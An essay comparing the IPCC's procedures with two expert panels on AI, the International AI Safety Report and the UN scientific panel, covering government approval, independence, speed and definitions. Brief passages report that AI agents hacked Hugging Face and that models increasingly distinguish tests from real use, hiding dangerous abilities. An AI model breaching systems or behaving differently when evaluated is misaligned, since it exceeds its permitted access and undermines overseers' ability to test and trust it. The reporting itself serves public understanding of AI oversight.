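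Global warming potential, a figure that converts other greenhouse gases into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, is an example of a hybrid. Lahn explains that some governments, the United States above all, wanted a treaty to cover several gases and so needed a common unit. The conversion depends heavily on how many years of warming are counted, because some gases stay in the atmosphere much longer than others. In 1990, IPCC scientists offered three time periods for discussion. Negotiators soon treated the figures as plain facts and built emission targets and carbon trading on them.

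Hybrid management builds on two objections Miller raised at the workshop, one about uniform domains and the other about the power of the bodies between them. *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics*, by Beck and Mahony, draws on Miller's work to add that international bodies lack the settled norms many countries have for relating science to politics. They also have to deal with other bodies that mix the two, as SBSTA does with the IPCC.

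The idea is convincing for SBSTA, where scientists have no formal way to hold the delegates to account. The IPCC is closer to Guston's model, because its authors control the chapters and can use them to resist changes to the summary. Even there, the political side is hardly a single principal, as the dispute over the current timetable shows. Miller's account is less useful for predicting which of these bodies will last than for describing their daily work.

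### The timetable dispute

The IPCC completed six assessments between 1990 and 2023, six to seven years apart on average. The seventh began in July 2023, and its synthesis report is due in 2029. Authors are already drafting the three working group reports, but governments have not agreed when these should appear.

Governments disagree about whether the IPCC should finish all three reports in time for the global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that will conclude in late 2028. According to Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, saying that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part. Developing countries are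 on both sides of the dispute.

The case for more time has some merit. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the bureaux selected the authors only in August 2025 and that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. By October 2026, governments had narrowed the choice to four schedules. Even the two fastest would deliver the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions after that phase, though before the final summit. The slowest would deliver both in 2029. In Cash and colleagues' terms, those who want the reports sooner are defending their salience, while those who want more time say they are defending the reports' credibility and legitimacy. Some governments may also prefer the stocktake to go ahead without the findings, but their motives are hard to prove.

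Governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a schedule at their October meeting in Addis Ababa, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They also failed to agree on a budget. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they met again online in December and approved money for 2027, but put off a decision on the schedule until a March meeting in Singapore. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, said the work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

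### The position of the United States

On 7 January 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum ordering the US government to leave the climate convention, the IPCC and dozens of other bodies (*Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, Federal Register, 2026). The IPCC has no exit procedure, because it is not a treaty and any UN member may take part. In practice, a government withdraws by no longer participating or contributing money.

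The United States had already started to do both. It missed the IPCC's meeting in March 2025, its first absence since 1988, and another in October. NASA ended its contract for the staff who support the IPCC's group on cutting emissions, and the government made no contribution for 2025. Carbon Brief calculates that the country has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, or $67 million. Other countries made up the difference when Trump cut the money in 2017, but by late 2025 the IPCC was warning that contributions were falling faster.

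The United States is a UN member, so it could presumably return by sending a delegation. The US government insisted on intergovernmental control, but it has no say in the wording of the reports while it stays away.

### Errors and the 2010 reforms

The IPCC's 2007 assessment warned that the Himalayan glaciers might disappear by 2035. De Pryck traces the date to a document cited in the assessment, in which 2350 was mistyped as 2035. Critics found this and other mistakes in 2009, around the time of "Climategate", when opponents falsely accused climate scientists of exaggerating global warming.

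The IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, to review its procedures, and the council reported in August 2010. Governments revised the rules over the next two years. The IPCC's decisions in Kampala (2011) covered the transparency and quality of review, anonymous reviewing and the approval sessions. The IPCC also strengthened the role of review editors and set out a procedure for investigating possible errors.

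Beck and Mahony show that this followed a pattern. The IPCC had created review editors in 1999, partly because of a controversy over its second assessment. Formal rules give critics less to attack, but they add bureaucracy and leave scientists less freedom to organize their own work. Beck and Mahony suggest that the IPCC's public standing may become more fragile as the organization becomes more monolithic.

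### Whether consensus understates risk

Critics often accuse the IPCC of understating dangers, although the glacier error exaggerated one. One explanation is that governments remove alarming sentences. De Pryck writes that reaching consensus often means softening statements and avoiding contentious subjects. She also describes how activist scientists leaked a draft summary on cutting emissions because they feared governments would weaken it.

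Another explanation lies with the scientists. Bremer and Wagner asked contributors why the climate has recently changed more than models led people to expect. The contributors replied that individual models do include such changes within their range, but the IPCC reports a combined picture that leaves out the most extreme results, or "tails". Bremer and Wagner connect this to scientists' habit of preferring highly certain findings. Although the habit is prudent in science, it can be reckless in government, because an unlikely disaster may be severe enough to require action.

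Nine interviews, mostly with senior scientists, cannot show how large the bias is. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) tested for it more directly in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, and found that sea level had risen about 60 percent faster than the IPCC's best estimate, while global temperature had closely matched its projections. Contributors from the physical science group also told Bremer and Wagner that political attempts to water down the summary fail because it is linked to the chapters.

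The IPCC has probably understated some risks, but the evidence does not show that every figure is biased. Removing governments from the approval process would not eliminate this understatement, because some of the caution comes from the scientists.

### The gap between knowledge and action

Greenhouse gases have continued to accumulate through all six assessments. Some researchers have concluded that the IPCC's task is futile and that scientists should abandon it. Bremer and Wagner heard similar frustration from contributors who do much unpaid work with little visible effect. Bremer and Wagner add, however, that the IPCC cannot be blamed for governments' failure to act.

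Scholars also dispute how much the IPCC has achieved. Lidskog and Sundqvist cite an early study by Shardul Agrawala, who held that neither the climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 would have been possible without the IPCC. Others object that too many things influence climate policy to isolate one cause. Major IPCC reports preceded several of the agreements, but that alone does not show that the reports produced them.

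The best defence of line-by-line approval is that it commits governments to the findings. De Pryck argues that a consensus governments have reached in the IPCC is hard to challenge in the climate negotiations. Delegates cannot easily call a finding unproven when their own government has approved the sentence stating it. The timetable dispute is indirect evidence for this, since governments would be unlikely to argue for almost three years about when the reports should appear if they thought the reports made no difference.

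But governments commit to a statement of fact, not to a policy, and the commitment can be weak. Four countries refused to welcome the 1.5°C report two months after governments had approved its summary. If the US government stays away from the approval sessions for the current assessment, it will not have agreed to anything, which would also leave a large gap in the commitment.

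## Expert panels on AI: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

Two expert panels now assess AI research for governments. The IPCC served as a model for both, but in a large departure from it, no government approves either panel's text. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's panel. Bengio says in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC inspired the safety report. Critics and supporters quickly called the UN panel an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025).

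### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

Early proposals differed over how much of the IPCC to copy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, proposed a panel in the *Financial Times*. Like the IPCC, it would have done no research of its own and made no policy proposals, but computer scientists would have run it, without diplomats.

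In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues doubted that one body could do everything and proposed dividing the work. The UN would produce broad reports with deep involvement from its member states, while independent scientists would write a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI. They expected the UN reports to have more political legitimacy and the scientists' report to be faster.

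While governments were negotiating the UN panel, the Oxford white paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a way to involve them without giving each one a veto. An Advisory Council of 40 states could amend a report's language by a two-thirds majority. It would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by the same majority. In the IPCC, a handful of governments can block a sentence. If all 40 council members voted, a handful could not do so, but 27 could rewrite one.

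### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, started the International AI Safety Report. The British government commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to its notice on the *International AI Safety Report* (2024). An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

The rules for the first report, which the British government published as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Countries nominate advisers, who comment on drafts, and the Chair tries to bring them to a consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides, and advisers who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix.

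Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second International AI Safety Report with a team of more than 30. None of the writers lists a leading AI developer as an employer. They describe the role of their advisers, who came from more than 30 countries and international organizations, as "technical feedback only". The published list of advisers includes China but not the United States. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed drafts, as did many civil society groups.

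The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, jointly provide the secretariat. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat helps recruit the writers, collates the advisers' comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the Chair on making the report suitable for policymakers. These tasks give one government's institute some influence over an international report, even though it has no formal say over the wording. The Crown also owns the report's copyright.

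The 2026 report's passage on AI progress up to 2030 shows how it handles uncertain evidence. The report says that current trends are consistent with continued improvement. Progress could slow if data or energy runs short, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The executive summary calls all three plausible and does not rank them. Experts who disagree about the future could all accept this passage, but it offers limited help to a minister who has to decide which future to prepare for.

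### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution A/RES/79/325, which it adopted by consensus. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The panel writes an annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts for the Dialogue, and can issue shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. It cannot cover military uses or prescribe policy.

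More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country. In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Two Americans are nonetheless on the panel, since members serve in a personal capacity. Ukraine abstained, citing the Russian nominee's links to state institutions, including a bank.

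Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, described the panel's work to the General Assembly in June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members chose seven themes and formed a working group on each. Every member could sign off on the final report or have a disagreement stated in it, but no member could veto the majority view. No member recorded a disagreement. Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and told governments to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

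The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment, for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may get the evidence they need too late to act on it. The safety report uses the same term, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the panel had relied on that report's synthesis of impacts and risks. Besides Bengio, the panel includes two senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups would be.

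Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel's report does not establish its independence. The report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. Ressa had told the General Assembly that members disclose conflicts of interest on an ongoing basis, but outsiders cannot see those disclosures to check them. Tucker and colleagues also object that the report presents a smooth consensus, although the panel has a mandate to document scientific disagreement. They say that none of this is evidence of capture. Dignum is not an opponent of the idea, having sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

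The panel does not appear to have published its rules of procedure. Britain asked it to do so on the day of the appointments, and asked in June whether it would publish its methodology. The co-chairs explained parts of their process at that meeting but did not answer the question about publication. The IPCC's procedures and the 2024 rules for the safety report are public. Publishing the panel's rules would take little effort and would let readers see how it settled disagreements that do not appear in the text.

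### The September brief as a test of speed

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer, which tested whether the panel could respond to events. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places the breach between May and July. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September, less than three months after the breach ended and in time for the General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders. By comparison, governments asked the IPCC for its report on 1.5°C of warming in 2015 and received it in 2018.

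The panel achieved this speed partly by releasing an "advance unedited version", and thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel's brief treated the breach mainly as a failure to align a model with human intentions, when it was a failure of corporate oversight. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but the graver concern is that training may lead agents to adopt their own goals. Both explanations can be true, but which one gets priority affects whether a government looks to researchers or to company law for a remedy.

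### The two bodies beside the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments agree on the scope and outline | The Chair, with advice from country nominees | The members, within the General Assembly's mandate |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The Chair | The members |
| Speed | Six to seven years per assessment | About a year | About a year, with briefs in between |
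| Ties to industry | Authors disclose interests confidentially to a standing committee | Companies review drafts, but no writer lists a leading developer as an employer | Four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology firm |

The division of labour between the two AI bodies partly resembles the one that Pouget, Dennis and colleagues proposed. The 2026 edition of the safety report dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, leaving broader questions to the UN panel and others. But their proposal called for governments to be deeply involved in the UN reports, whereas the actual UN panel gives governments less control over its text than the IPCC does.

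### How much say governments should have

This outcome followed a dispute between richer and poorer countries. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, as well as more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would set its rules. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member states decides such matters, but the UN panel has to decide them itself.

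Developing countries had a reason to want more influence. The panel's report says that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Britain can ask its own institute, but many poorer countries may have no comparable source of advice and depend more on the panel to address the questions that matter to them.

The argument against full independence is that governments ignore reports they had no part in. Oweke warns that isolation from governments can make scientific findings irrelevant to policymakers. For example, the intended readers of the Global Biodiversity Assessment largely ignored it. No government has endorsed any part of the UN panel's report, so any delegate is free to dismiss it.

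Governments want incompatible things from the panel. At the June meeting, the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India wanted the panel to avoid policy prescription, and Russia wanted it to stay away from military matters. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations, because recommendations would quickly politicize it. With line-by-line approval, governments would have brought these disagreements into the drafting, and the panel could hardly have produced a report in under five months.

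Governments still have some power over the panel. Its members' terms end in February 2029, and most of its named funders are governments. At the June meeting, Bengio asked governments to keep paying for in-person meetings. The UN bureaucracy also has a role. Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own interests in AI policy, but that office now coordinates the secretariat. According to the UN, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the findings need no UN approval.

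A reasonable compromise would let governments propose questions and comment publicly on drafts while panel members keep control of the wording. This would address the worry about relevance, which depends largely on the questions, and avoid approval sessions like the IPCC's. It would not commit governments to the findings, but the United States, whose commitment matters most, opposes the panel's existence and is unlikely to commit under any procedure.

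### The panel's definition of AI

The UN panel makes no recommendations, but its definition of AI may still have political consequences. Salvaggio compares it with earlier official definitions in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea that someone designs the system. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience, without mentioning objectives or the people who set them.

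Salvaggio argues that this language makes AI sound like a person and hides the developers' responsibility, and that policies built on the definition will do the same. He connects this language to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which directs attention to what systems might do and away from who built them that way.

The textual comparison is convincing, but the predicted effect on policy is less so. A law can define AI without mentioning developers and still give them duties, as the EU's AI Act does by defining "providers" separately. Salvaggio himself quotes the panel as saying that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. But he is right that agreement among 40 experts does not make the definition neutral. Choosing what to leave out is a form of boundary work, and the panel could have explained why it departed from the OECD's wording.

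### Where the climate analogy fails

The most obvious difference from climate science is pace. The UN panel cites a study finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. That is a three- to eightfold increase in a year, so even an annual report can be badly out of date before the next one appears. In February 2026 the safety report said that agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. In July the UN panel wrote that agents would soon complete tasks that take days or weeks if the trend continued. Climate science also produces surprises, but its best estimates of warming do not usually become obsolete in a few months.

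Working faster solves only part of this problem, because assessments depend on other people's research. Bengio told the General Assembly that studies of AI's effects take months or years to publish, while companies deploy the technology without waiting for the results. The 2024 rules for the safety report allow some sources that have not been peer reviewed. This makes the report more current, but its writers must check more of the research themselves.

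Companies also own much of the important evidence. Researchers need permission to examine an unreleased model or a developer's internal tests, whereas scientists anywhere can measure carbon dioxide in the air and compare their results. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel may have had little choice, since it has no power to demand data. It could still label which findings rest on company evidence and which outsiders have reproduced. Institutes such as AISI could supply some independent results where companies voluntarily give them access. Testing is also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

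Climate and AI panels both face strategic rivalry, though to different degrees. Oil exporters have fought over the IPCC's wording for decades. But every country emits greenhouse gases, while American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. Broad agreement among other governments would therefore have limited effect on how companies develop the most capable systems. When the US representative objected to the panel, she spoke of technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". A government that sees AI this way has reason to keep what it knows from its rivals, and the panel's mandate excludes military uses, where secrecy is likely to be greatest.
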